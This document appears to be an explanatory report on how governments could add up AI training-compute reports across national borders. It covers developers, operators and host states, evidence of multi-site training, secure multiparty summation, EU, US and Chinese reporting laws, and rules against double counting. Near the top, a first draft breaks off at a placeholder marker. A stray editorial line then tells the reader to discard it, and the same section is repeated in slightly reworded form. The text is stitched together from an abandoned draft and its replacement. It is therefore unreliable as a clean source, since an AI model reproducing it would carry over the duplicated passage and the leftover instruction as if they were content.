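# Adding up AI compute reports across national borders

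## What a cross-border compute total is and why it is needed

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which specialized chips carry out over weeks or months. One operation on decimal numbers is called a floating-point operation (FLOP), and a model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it. Regulators are interested in training compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because someone at the data center can estimate it without looking inside the model. When a developer trains a model at data centers in more than one country, the cross-border compute total is the sum of the training compute from each site.

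The developer can calculate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses a common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^26 FLOP. The company that runs the data center usually cannot see the model, but it can estimate compute from how many chips the customer had and for how long. For example, 100,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would together reach 4 × 10^25 FLOP in about eleven and a half days.

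Either count can go into a compute report, a statement of how much computing a developer used at a given site in a given period or training run. The reports from one country's sites add up to a national subtotal, and the national subtotals add up to the cross-border total.

### Developer, operator and host state

The developer is the company that trains the model, and the operator is the company that runs the data center, often a different firm. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers partly from satellite pictures, reports in *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* that Oracle owns the chips at a site under construction there and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI warns that it may be unclear who owns or uses a site's chips. A photograph can show cooling units on a roof but not whose model is being trained inside, so someone with access to the records has to report it.

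A data center is subject to the law of the country where it stands, called the host state, whoever owns it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) says that host governments may have legal powers to make American companies disclose data or change their operations, and that even close allies may have data-localization rules that don't match US interests. One training run can involve a developer from one country, an operator from another, and a data center in a third.

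Suppose a developer headquartered in country A trains one model at three sites, and an international agreement forbids any training run above 100 units, where one unit is 10^24 FLOP. Several proposals for a compute cap describe this kind of agreement.

| Host state | Operator's state | Compute used (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 40 |
| B | A | 35 |
| C | C | 30 |
| **Total** | | **105** |

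No single site or national subtotal comes near the cap. If Country A's law also covered its companies' foreign sites, its count would rise from 40 to 75, still under the cap. The run exceeds the cap by 5 units, but only someone with all three figures can tell.

The developer has all three, and Country A may well ask it for the total. But B and C would then have to trust a number that a company gave to its own government, and A would have nothing to check it against. Reports from the sites provide a second count, from the companies that ran the machines. If the two counts disagree, the governments can ask why.

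The example's numbers are small by current standards. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Outside estimates usually put GPT-4's training compute at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 units, so that site could reach the cap of 100 units in about a week. With a cap that low, a government could catch many large runs by watching its own biggest data centers. The cross-border total starts to matter when the cap is higher than the compute a developer uses at any single site. That could happen if the agreement sets a generous cap, or if power and chips are so scarce that developers have to spread the work across sites.

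### Training across sites and across borders

The clearest evidence that frontier developers train outside their home country comes from China. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that renting capacity in overseas data centers, mostly in Southeast Asia, had become crucial for Chinese companies that wanted to train leading models. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced Nvidia chips abroad, and the effects suggest how much their training had depended on it. Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

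Some of these companies also build their own data centers. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reported that Chinese internet companies had been building them in Southeast Asia for two years. Both foreign arrangements in the example therefore have real counterparts. A Chinese company's own data center in Malaysia would be like the site in B, and capacity rented from a local firm would be like the site in C.

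This particular pattern may be shrinking. The new US rules cover Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to CNA_PLACEHOLDER

The draft above broke off at a faulty source marker. Please discard it and use the complete section below.

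## What a cross-border compute total is and why it is needed

A model's training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, used to train it. Regulators are interested in this number because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and because someone at the data center can estimate it without looking inside the model. If a developer trains a model at data centers in more than one country, the cross-border compute total is the sum of the training compute used at each site.

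The developer can calculate the number from the model's size and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb, which Seferis and Fist (2026) use in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 FLOP. The company that runs the data center usually cannot see the model, but it knows how many chips the customer had and for how long. If 100,000 chips each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they reach 4 × 10^25 FLOP in about eleven and a half days.

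Either count can go into a compute report, which records how much computing a developer used at a given site in a given period or training run. The reports from one country's sites add up to a national subtotal, and the national subtotals add up to the cross-border total.

### Developer, operator and host state

The developer is the company that trains the model, and the operator is the company that runs the data center. They are often different firms. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them at a site under construction in New Mexico, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers partly from satellite pictures, warns that a site's chip owner and user may be unclear. A photograph can show cooling units on a roof but not whose model is being trained inside, so someone with access to the records has to report it.

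The country where a data center stands is the host state, and its law applies to the building whoever owns it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) says that governments hosting American infrastructure may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change its operations, and that even close allies may have data-localization rules that don't match US interests. One training run can involve a developer from one country, an operator from another, and a data center in a third.

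Suppose a developer headquartered in country A trains one model at three sites. An international agreement, like those described in several proposals for a compute cap, forbids any training run above 100 units, where one unit is 10^24 FLOP.

| Host state | Operator's state | Compute used (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 40 |
| B | A | 35 |
| C | C | 30 |
| **Total** | | **105** |

No single site or national subtotal comes near the cap. If Country A's law covered its companies' foreign sites, it might see 75 units instead of its own 40, but that is still under the cap. The run exceeds the cap by 5 units, and only someone with all three figures can tell.

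Country A may well ask the developer, which has all three. But B and C would then have to trust a number that a company gave to its own government, and A would have nothing to check it against. Reports from the sites provide a second count, from the companies that ran the machines, and the governments can ask about any difference between the two.

The example's numbers are small by current standards. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Outside estimates usually put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 units, so that site could use up the cap of 100 units in about a week. With a cap that low, a government could catch many large runs by watching its own biggest data centers. The cross-border total matters when the cap is higher than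 what a developer does at any single site. That could happen because the agreement sets a high cap, or because a shortage of power and chips forces developers to spread the work across sites.

### Training across sites and across borders

The clearest evidence that frontier developers train outside their home country comes from China. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that renting computing capacity in overseas data centers, mostly in Southeast Asia, had become crucial for Chinese companies that wanted to train leading models. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on these companies' remote access to advanced Nvidia chips abroad. The effects suggest that training had depended heavily on that access. Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned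 that its major release cycles could stretch from six months to more than a year.

Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reported that Chinese internet companies had also been building their own data centers in Southeast Asia for two years. Both foreign arrangements in the example therefore have real counterparts. A Chinese company's own data center in Malaysia would be like the site in B, and capacity rented from a local firm would be like the site in C.

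This pattern may be becoming less common. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) lists Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand as the countries that face tighter US restrictions on advanced chips, and AsiaOne reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets to Chinese suppliers. But in September 2026 Alibaba announced its first cloud regions in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands, and more capacity in Malaysia, Germany, the United Arab Emirates and France (Ma, 2026, *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand*). Two months later its chief executive said the company might lower its long-term target for data-center capacity. Much of the newly announced capacity will presumably be used to answer customers' queries rather than train models, but the announcement does not separate the two.

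American developers have had less reason to leave. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), and a training run that uses five American sites is still under one government's jurisdiction. Power shortages, slow permits and local opposition are now making it harder to build in the United States. Brookings points to the agreements the US president announced in May 2025 for frontier AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It adds that location matters much less for training than for answering users' queries, because during training nobody is waiting for a reply. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) later reported that a network of smaller, hardened sites would replace the Emirati project's planned single campus of ten square miles near Abu Dhabi, after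 Iran named the campus as a target.

Large developers routinely train a single model across several sites. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025) describes training that model family on several groups of 8,960 of Google's own chips, spread over multiple data centers. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) confirms this and reports that the system spent 93% of its time on productive work, compared with 97% in an earlier, smaller run. Neither document names the countries. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 across several buildings. Meta now wants to train on millions of chips. No single location has enough electricity for that, so the company expects to link regions that may be more than 200 kilometers apart.

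Distance slows training because the chips have to keep exchanging updates to the model, but engineers have found ways to work around this. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026) had each cluster train its own copy of the model and occasionally merge its changes with the others', without waiting for slow or broken clusters. The team mainly wanted to protect training from hardware failures, and its models were about as good as those trained the ordinary way. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* looked at electricity instead, and concluded that a developer could feasibly spread one very large run over dozens of sites thousands of kilometers apart. Its example used the spare capacity of 23 existing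 gas power plants and 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable.

One published experiment did cross national borders, on a very small scale. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) trained a single language model with 0.6 billion parameters on three public supercomputers: Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in the United States. The model came out clearly worse than one the team trained at a single site. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 34.7, against 28.2 for the single-site model. The team calls the result operational rather than competitive, meaning that the method lets researchers pool scattered allocations of computer time but does not produce a better model.

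The coordinating software gave blocks of training data to whichever site was ready for more and recorded what each one finished. Frontier completed 1,181 blocks, LUMI 649 and Snellius 215, or about 58%, 32% and 11% of the work. Nobody set these shares in advance; they depended on how fast each machine ran and when it was available. If large developers work in the same way, even they won't know each country's subtotal until the run is over, and a forecast filed beforehand could be quite inaccurate.

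There is good evidence that frontier developers use sites in several countries and that one frontier training run can span several data centers. Public documents do not yet show a frontier model trained in a single run across a national border. The case for cross-border totals depends on how easily a developer could split a run between countries.

### Whether anyone could connect the reports

A total also requires someone to recognize that three reports from three companies concern the same model. Seferis and Fist, who work on AI policy, examined whether cloud providers' records would be enough for this and concluded that detection across providers is "probably both feasible and practical". Their argument depends on the assumption that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. These providers already verify who their customers are and log the hardware each customer reserves, how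 long the customer uses it and how much data moves in and out. If they shared this information with each other or with a central body, that body could group the workloads by customer and add up the compute.

They also suggest looking at workloads from about 10^24 operations upward when the legal threshold is 10^26, because a body that hears only about runs near the limit has no smaller runs to add up. In the example, a rule that required reports only above 50 units would produce no reports.

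Seferis and Fist's argument rests on stated assumptions. They did not try their method on real records, and they say that the public datasets of cloud workloads don't resemble frontier training. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz similarly put the number of companies with enough computing power for frontier models at around a dozen, even if each spreads it over many sites. The article cautions that developers may find it easier to spread out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error, because it needs less communication between chips.

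This sharing exists only in part, and Seferis and Fist see the main obstacle as political and legislative. The United States, the European Union and China would have to coordinate, set up an international regulatory body and agree on a standard procedure. Seferis and Fist think providers might voluntarily exchange some information before then. This seems plausible between two American companies, but much less so between an American company and a Chinese one. A short list of companies makes the search easier, but the companies are still under different governments. In the example, A can question its own company about the sites in A and B, but the operator in C answers to C.

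### Adding figures without showing them

Governments may not want to send every report to one office to be added up, though that would be the simplest procedure. According to Brookings, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data-center facilities in the Middle East in March 2026. A list of how much frontier training each building does would be useful to anyone planning another attack. Companies also have reasons to hide the figures from competitors. The agreement needs only the total of 105, which can be computed without showing anyone the individual figures of 40, 35 and 30.

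The general name for these methods is secure multiparty computation. Fabianek, Krenn and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Computation and Trustless Data Intermediaries in Data Spaces*, set out its three roles, following the international standard ISO/IEC 4922:

- Input parties hold the secret figures. In the example these could be the three operators, or an authority in each host state that collects the operators' reports.
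- Computing parties receive the figures in a disguised form and do the arithmetic, without seeing what is behind them.
- Result parties learn the answer. For a compute total, the result party is the receiver, meaning the state or body that is entitled to know it.

One institution can hold more than one role. No such system is known to operate for AI compute anywhere, although the arithmetic is easy.

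A simple way to disguise each figure is to split it into random-looking pieces, called shares. All sums are modulo 1000, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 1000. To split its 40, the input party in A picks two random numbers between 0 and 999, say 712 and 250, and then chooses 78 as the third so that the three add up to 1,040, which leaves a remainder of 40. It sends each share to a different computing party. The input parties in B and C do the same with their own figures.

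| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Sum modulo 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure | 712 | 250 | 78 | 40 |
| B's figure | 104 | 633 | 298 | 35 |
| C's figure | 561 | 17 | 452 | 30 |
| Each party's sum | 377 | 900 | 828 | 105 |

Each computing party adds the three shares in its own column and sends the result to the receiver. The receiver adds the three results, 377, 900 and 828, gets 2,105, and keeps 105. This works because the nine shares have the same total whether they are added by row or by column.

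A party's figure can't be worked out from one or even two of its three shares. Suppose parties 1 and 2 compare their shares of A's figure, which are 712 and 250. If the missing share is 78, A's figure is 40. If it is 73, the figure is 35, and if it is 938, the figure is 900. Every figure from 0 to 999 fits exactly one possible third share, and the two known shares don't make any figure more likely than another, so no amount of computing power would help the two parties find A's figure.

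The modulus must be larger than any possible total. With a modulus of 1,000, totals of 105 and 1,105 would both appear as 105. A working system would use a much larger modulus and finer units than 10^24 FLOP, which would add almost no overhead.

The protection ends if all three computing parties pool their shares, because together they can rebuild every figure. The technique therefore assumes that they won't, which Fabianek and colleagues call the non-collusion assumption and consider the main difficulty in using it in practice. This makes choosing the computing parties as much a political question as a technical one. This simple version also needs every party to take part. If party 3 withholds its 828, the total can't be calculated.

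The total also reveals some information about each country's figure. If the authority in A learns that the total is 105, it can subtract its own 40 to find that B and C contributed 65 between them. If only two countries were in the sum, each could work out the other's exact figure.

Correct addition also does not make the reports accurate. If the records in C miss a third of the work and its input party enters 20 instead of 30, the computing parties can make no errors and the receiver will still get a total of 95, which is under the cap.

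## Which governments can require a report, and where reports go today

Companies rarely volunteer their compute figures, so a cross-border total depends on governments with the legal power to demand them. A government can have that power if the data center is on its territory, if the operator or developer is one of its companies, or if the developer sells the model in its market. Governments have made little use of this power so far. Of the laws described below, only the EU's AI Act now requires developers to file a training-compute figure, and none requires operators to file one.

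### Four grounds for demanding a report

Two principles of international law cover most government demands for compute reports. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that the territorial principle gives a state authority over conduct that happens on its territory or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle gives it authority over its own citizens and companies, even when they act abroad. A host state relies on the territorial principle, and an operator's or developer's home state relies on the nationality principle. Selling a model in a country arguably has effects there, but a government with a large market can also make reporting a condition of sale.

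Suppose the developer in the earlier example sells its model in A and in a fourth country, D, which hosts none of the sites. The table shows how many of the 105 units each government could learn about on each ground.

| Ground | Who reports | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site is on its territory | Operator | 40 | 35 | 30 | 0 |
| The operator is its company | Operator | 75 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
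| The developer is its company | Developer | 105 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The developer sells the model in its market | Developer | 105 | 0 | 0 | 105 |

A's first two figures overlap, because an operator from A runs the site in A. Together they give it 75 units, not 115.

No government can reach the total of 105 units from operators' reports, because no country has all the sites or all the operators. Only the developer can supply the whole total. D can require that figure as a condition of selling in its market, but cannot check it. B and C can get records from the machines themselves, but only for 35 and 30 units respectively, and they have no leverage over a developer that sells nothing there.

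A government with a legal claim to records may still not receive them. Richardson and colleagues point out that this depends on the government's enforcement power, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the states involved. A and B can both claim the records of the site in B, but B may have rules against sending them abroad.

Some governments already use the nationality principle to get data stored in other countries. Richardson and colleagues note that both the United States and China have laws that make their companies hand over data wherever they store it. Congress passed the American law, the CLOUD Act of 2018, after the government had trouble getting data that American companies kept in foreign data centers, according to Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) in *Governing Through the Cloud*. Laws like these help an investigator who already knows what to ask for, but they don't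 require companies to report regularly.

### Who hosts the chips and who runs them

The territorial ground is only useful to a country that has AI data centers. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, counts the cloud regions (groups of connected data centers in one area) of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, as of October 2023. There were 187 regions in 39 countries, but only 30 of those countries had a region that offered GPUs, the chips most developers use for AI. The United States and China had 49 of the 101 regions with GPUs. Nvidia's H100, then the best chip for training, was available in eight American regions and one Dutch one.

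At that time, most governments had no large public-cloud site for AI training on their territory. The census counted cloud regions rather than chips, and it left out Google's own AI chips and the clusters that companies build for themselves. It is also three years old and predates the United Arab Emirates' 2025 data-center deal, so it found no GPUs in the three cloud regions it counted there.

Richardson and colleagues looked at the operators instead, counting any company that ran a data center or provided cloud services from it. In 2024 they searched for data-center projects in 193 countries outside the United States. They asked an AI search tool the same question about each country, then checked the news articles, government announcements and industry reports by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects, worth about $360 billion, in 123 countries.

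American companies operated 18% of these projects, but those projects made up 48% of the total investment value. Investment stands in for computing power here because most projects don't publish their chip counts. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of value was 56%. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5% of the total value, and those operated by companies from the host country made up only 11%.

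Sites like the one in B, where a foreign company runs the machines, are therefore very common. Many governments have paid for local data centers so they could control their own computing, but they may find that another government can also demand the records.

The team also estimated that the United States could reach 76% of the world's computing capacity. About 54% is on American soil, according to Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm. American operators run roughly 48% of the capacity elsewhere, which is another 22% of the world total. If that is right, the US government could require reports on about three-quarters of the world's capacity without any other government passing a law.

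This estimate is rough and could be wrong in either direction. The operator is unidentified for 36% of the investment value. American companies had about 75% of the rest, so their real share may be higher than 48%. But China publishes little about its data centers, and those missing from the data probably have few American operators. The data ends in the third quarter of 2024.

The team's list of well-known operators includes Equinix, which mainly rents out space and power in its data centers. Such a company may not know how much computing its tenants' chips have done, so even if the US government has authority over it, the government might learn only how much electricity the tenants used.

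Richardson and colleagues found only five host countries that had both American and Chinese operators: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. Outside these five, a developer that wanted to split a run between American and Chinese operators would usually have to use more than one country.

### What the main laws do with compute

A law can require a company to report its compute total, or it can use compute only to decide which companies have other duties. In the second case, the company calculates the total itself, and the government may never see it.

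| Law | Status in December 2026 | Compute threshold | Must the developer file its figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 FLOP | Yes, with the European Commission |
| US Executive Order 14110 | No longer in force | 10^26 operations | It had to, with the federal government |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 operations | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 10^26 operations | No |
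| China's generative AI measures | In force | None | No |

Computing counts toward all of these thresholds wherever it takes place. In the example, the EU's threshold is 10 units, and each of the three sites exceeds it alone. California's is 100 units, which the developer reaches only by adding up its computing in all three countries.

### The EU's figure from developers

Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that match the most advanced models. Its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which includes amendments up to July 27, 2026, says the developer must first notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that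 companies from outside the EU have the same duties if they put a model on the EU market. D relies on this ground in the example.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must give the Commission its estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and describe how it made the estimate. The developer should make a first estimate before the main training run, since it has to reserve the chips in advance. The Commission may therefore receive a forecast. The developer must also keep technical documentation up to date, including the computing resources it used, and the Commission's AI Office can ask to see it.

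The European Commission accepts any method of estimation if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. That is accurate enough to tell whether a model is far above 10^25 FLOP, but much less useful for checking whether a run is under a cap. If the cap were 100 units, a developer whose true total was 105 could report 81 and still be within the margin, because 30% of 81 is just over 24. A receiver who took the report at face value would think the run was well under the cap.

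The Commission also asks for a single number, without a breakdown by site or country. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommended that developers list the chips they had set aside for each phase of training, and possibly the network connections when the sites were far apart. The Commission's guidelines don't specifically require this, but the Commission could ask for it under its general power to request information.

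Erben and colleagues also considered how the Commission could check a reported figure. It could compare an estimate based on the hardware with one based on the size of the model and its training data. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and the team would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a developer had broken the rules, so a developer could hide a lot of computing below that threshold.

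Cloud companies' records would be a better check. But about 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so the Commission would have to enforce EU law abroad or find governments willing to help. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary fallback in which developers ask their cloud companies for the records and submit them as proof. A developer with something to hide could decline or leave out one of its cloud companies.

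Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission's records of older models may be incomplete. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, but it must also protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Neither the notification rule nor the guidelines provide for sending the compute figures to other governments.

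### The reports the United States stopped requiring

The United States briefly had the beginnings of a broader reporting system under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. As Heim and colleagues describe it, developers had to report the total training compute of models above 10^26 operations, along with safety test results. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Cloud companies would have to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer used their services to train a large model.

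The cluster rule applied to clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. A developer could do the same work on a smaller cluster in a couple of months, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the rule would miss some sites capable of frontier training.

The Commerce Department proposed two rules to carry out the order, one for cloud companies in January 2024 and one for developers in September 2024 (*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*). The developer rule would have covered current and planned training, safety-test results and the measures developers took to meet safety goals. Both rules were still proposals when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later order required a review of everything done under the revoked order and told agencies to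 suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

Even if the order had survived, it would not have required cloud operators to report on domestic customers. If A is the United States, the developer would have reported 105 units, but A's operators would have had nothing to report about its training. The government's only figure would have come from the company with the most reason to keep it low. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the cloud companies' duties to domestic customers partly for this reason.

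The legal basis was also fairly weak. The order relied on the Defense Production Act to get information from developers. Heim and colleagues say the act lets the government collect information to assess American industry but doesn't set up continuous reporting. The rules on foreign customers depended on emergency economic powers, which require the president to keep declaring a national emergency. A permanent system would probably need a new law.

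### Laws that only decide who is covered

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish certain safety information and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. The law doesn't require developers to tell the state how much compute they used.

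This makes a mistake hard to notice. The developer in the example might forget the site in C or decide that it was a separate project. The developer would then count 75 units, conclude that the model was below the threshold, and send California no figure to question.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that the state has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From January 2027, they will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Neither duty requires them to file a compute total. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If the state asked, an auditor with access to a developer's records could check its compute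 count.

Congress has not enacted any of the three major proposals described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026): the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could presumably see how much computing a developer did at all its sites, including foreign ones, but they would still rely on the developer's own records.

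China requires reports on public AI services rather than on training runs. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, companies whose public services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The measures set no compute threshold and don't require companies to report the total FLOP used in training. A Chinese developer that trains a model in Malaysia would have to file before offering it to the public in China, but the measures don't require it to state how much compute it used in Malaysia. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that Chinese policy circles have discussed compute thresholds, so this could change.

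### The case for reports from operators

Heim and colleagues want governments to use cloud companies and other operators as a second source of information, mainly because AI companies have growing incentives to misreport what they do and regulators have few ways to catch them. Operators' billing records already give an upper limit on a customer's training compute. Operators can narrow the estimate with data on power use, network traffic and the chips' own activity counters, without reading the customer's code or data.

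The idea comes from banking, where thousands of banks must verify their customers' identities and keep records to prevent money laundering. Only a few companies can host frontier training, so they would be much easier to supervise, and each tends to serve several developers.

Heim and colleagues would in many cases have operators keep these records and hand them over only in response to a legal request, though regulators might require automatic reports on large training runs. They also raise the option of operators reporting only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would protect privacy but miss the run in the example, which looks legal from each site, so a cross-border total needs routine reports.

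The argument is weakest where the operator and the developer are the same company or close partners. Google trains its models in its own data centers, and Heim and colleagues mention OpenAI's ties to Microsoft and Anthropic's to Amazon. They warn that such companies have unusually strong incentives to agree on a false report. Without safeguards, the second count could just repeat the first. Heim and colleagues suggest more outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme, and possibly rules that keep operators independent of their customers.

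They also think operator reporting has to be international. If one country imposes it alone, customers can move to operators elsewhere, and the governments that care most about oversight then see less. Some countries might even advertise their lighter rules, as Ireland attracted companies with low taxes. Requiring reports on foreign customers can also conflict with the privacy laws of those customers' home countries, even when the two governments are allies.

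One proposal for allies is that an operator report to the government of the customer's home country, which would then share some information with the operator's government. In the example, the operators would all report to A, because the developer is from A. This would give A reports totaling 105 units from the companies that ran the machines, which A could compare with the developer's own figure. B and C would have to trust A to pass on what it learned, which close allies might accept. But if C were a rival of A, it would be giving A a record of what happens inside its own data centers and hoping for something in return.

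Heim and colleagues suggest two ways to bring in more countries. One is a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering. The other is a club whose members get access to advanced chips only if they adopt the reporting rules. The club would depend on the United States and its partners keeping their lead in chipmaking, and it could damage the American chip industry if customers went elsewhere.

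They present all this as a starting point and say they have not worked out the international legal questions. They also expect governments to be tempted to misuse any access the system gives them, because frontier AI is so valuable. That risk gives a country a strong reason to refuse to send its operators' reports abroad in readable form.

### What no authority receives

Under current law, the European Commission receives the closest thing to a cross-border total, but only for models that developers put on the EU market. A developer that sells only in China or the United States doesn't have to send it anything. The figure can be a forecast, can be off by 30%, and comes without a list of sites.

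None of these laws requires operators to report how much training each customer does, so no government has a national subtotal built from such reports. In the example, if D is the EU, the Commission would get one number from the developer, but nobody would get the 40, the 35 or the 30.

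## Combining reports without gaps or double counting

Before anyone adds up the figures that the three governments in the example collect from operators, the governments have to agree which of them reports each site, what unit they use, what period a report covers and which work belongs to the model. If they don't, the total can be wrong even when every report is accurate. If the addition uses disguised shares, the receiver sees only the total and can't tell where the error came from.

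### Assigning each site to one country

No published standard specifies whether a site's compute should count toward the host state, the operator's state or the developer's state, so the table shows the example under each rule. The last two rows show what happens when governments follow different rules.

| Counting rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All count by host state | 40 | 35 | 30 | 105 |
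| All count by operator's state | 75 | 0 | 30 | 105 |
| All count by developer's state | 105 | 0 | 0 | 105 |
| A counts by operator, B and C by host | 75 | 35 | 30 | **140** |
| A and C count by host, B by operator | 40 | 0 | 30 | **70** |

Any of the three rules gives 105 if everyone follows it. The total is 140 when A collects from its own companies and B collects from everyone on its territory, because both then count the site in B. In the last row, A leaves that site out because it is abroad, and B leaves it out because the operator is foreign. Nobody counts its 35 units, so the run appears to be well under the cap of 100.

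Double counting can also make a legal run look illegal. If each site had done 5 fewer units, the true total would be 90, but the same mixture of rules would give 120.

The host-state rule is probably the easiest to apply, because a building is rarely in two countries, while an operator may be a joint venture or a subsidiary of a subsidiary. The developer's-state rule leaves the whole count to A, so it loses the independent figures from B and C. The drawback of the host-state rule is that a machine's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. B's 35 units therefore don't measure how much compute B's own developers use, which would be a problem for a quota on each country but not for a cap on each run.

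The host-state rule also fails if a host stays out of the agreement. Without B, the total falls to 70. One solution is for the host state to report if it is a member, and for the operator's state to report otherwise. A would then report 75 and C 30. If B joined later, A would have to stop reporting the site in B the day B started reporting it.

### How central banks count international lending

Banking has had this problem for decades. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, collects two sets of figures on international lending. For the locational statistics, each central bank reports on the banking offices in its country, whoever owns them. For the consolidated statistics, it reports on the worldwide business of the banks headquartered there.

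Suppose the London branch of a German bank lends $100 million to a company in Brazil. The loan appears under the United Kingdom in the locational statistics and under Germany in the consolidated ones. The BIS publishes both sets but does not add them together. The locational reports also record the nationality of each office's parent bank, so an analyst can regroup them by nationality without asking the banks for more data.

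A compute agreement could do the same. The host-state figures of 40, 35 and 30 would add up to 105, as would the operator's-state figures of 75 and 30. If B reported 25 instead of 35, the host-state total would fall to 95, and the mismatch would prompt questions. However, the company that runs the site in B supplies both figures, so the check can catch a government that loses or alters a report, but not an operator that gives both governments the same false figure.

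Lending inside a banking group can also cause double counting. If the London branch had borrowed its $100 million from the head office in Frankfurt, the BIS's locational statistics would show two international loans totaling $200 million. The consolidated statistics leave out the internal loan. Chips can also be counted twice when one cloud company rents them from another. If the operator in C rented 10 of its 30 units from another company and both companies reported them, C's subtotal would be 40. The agreement could prevent this by taking reports only from the company that physically runs the chips.

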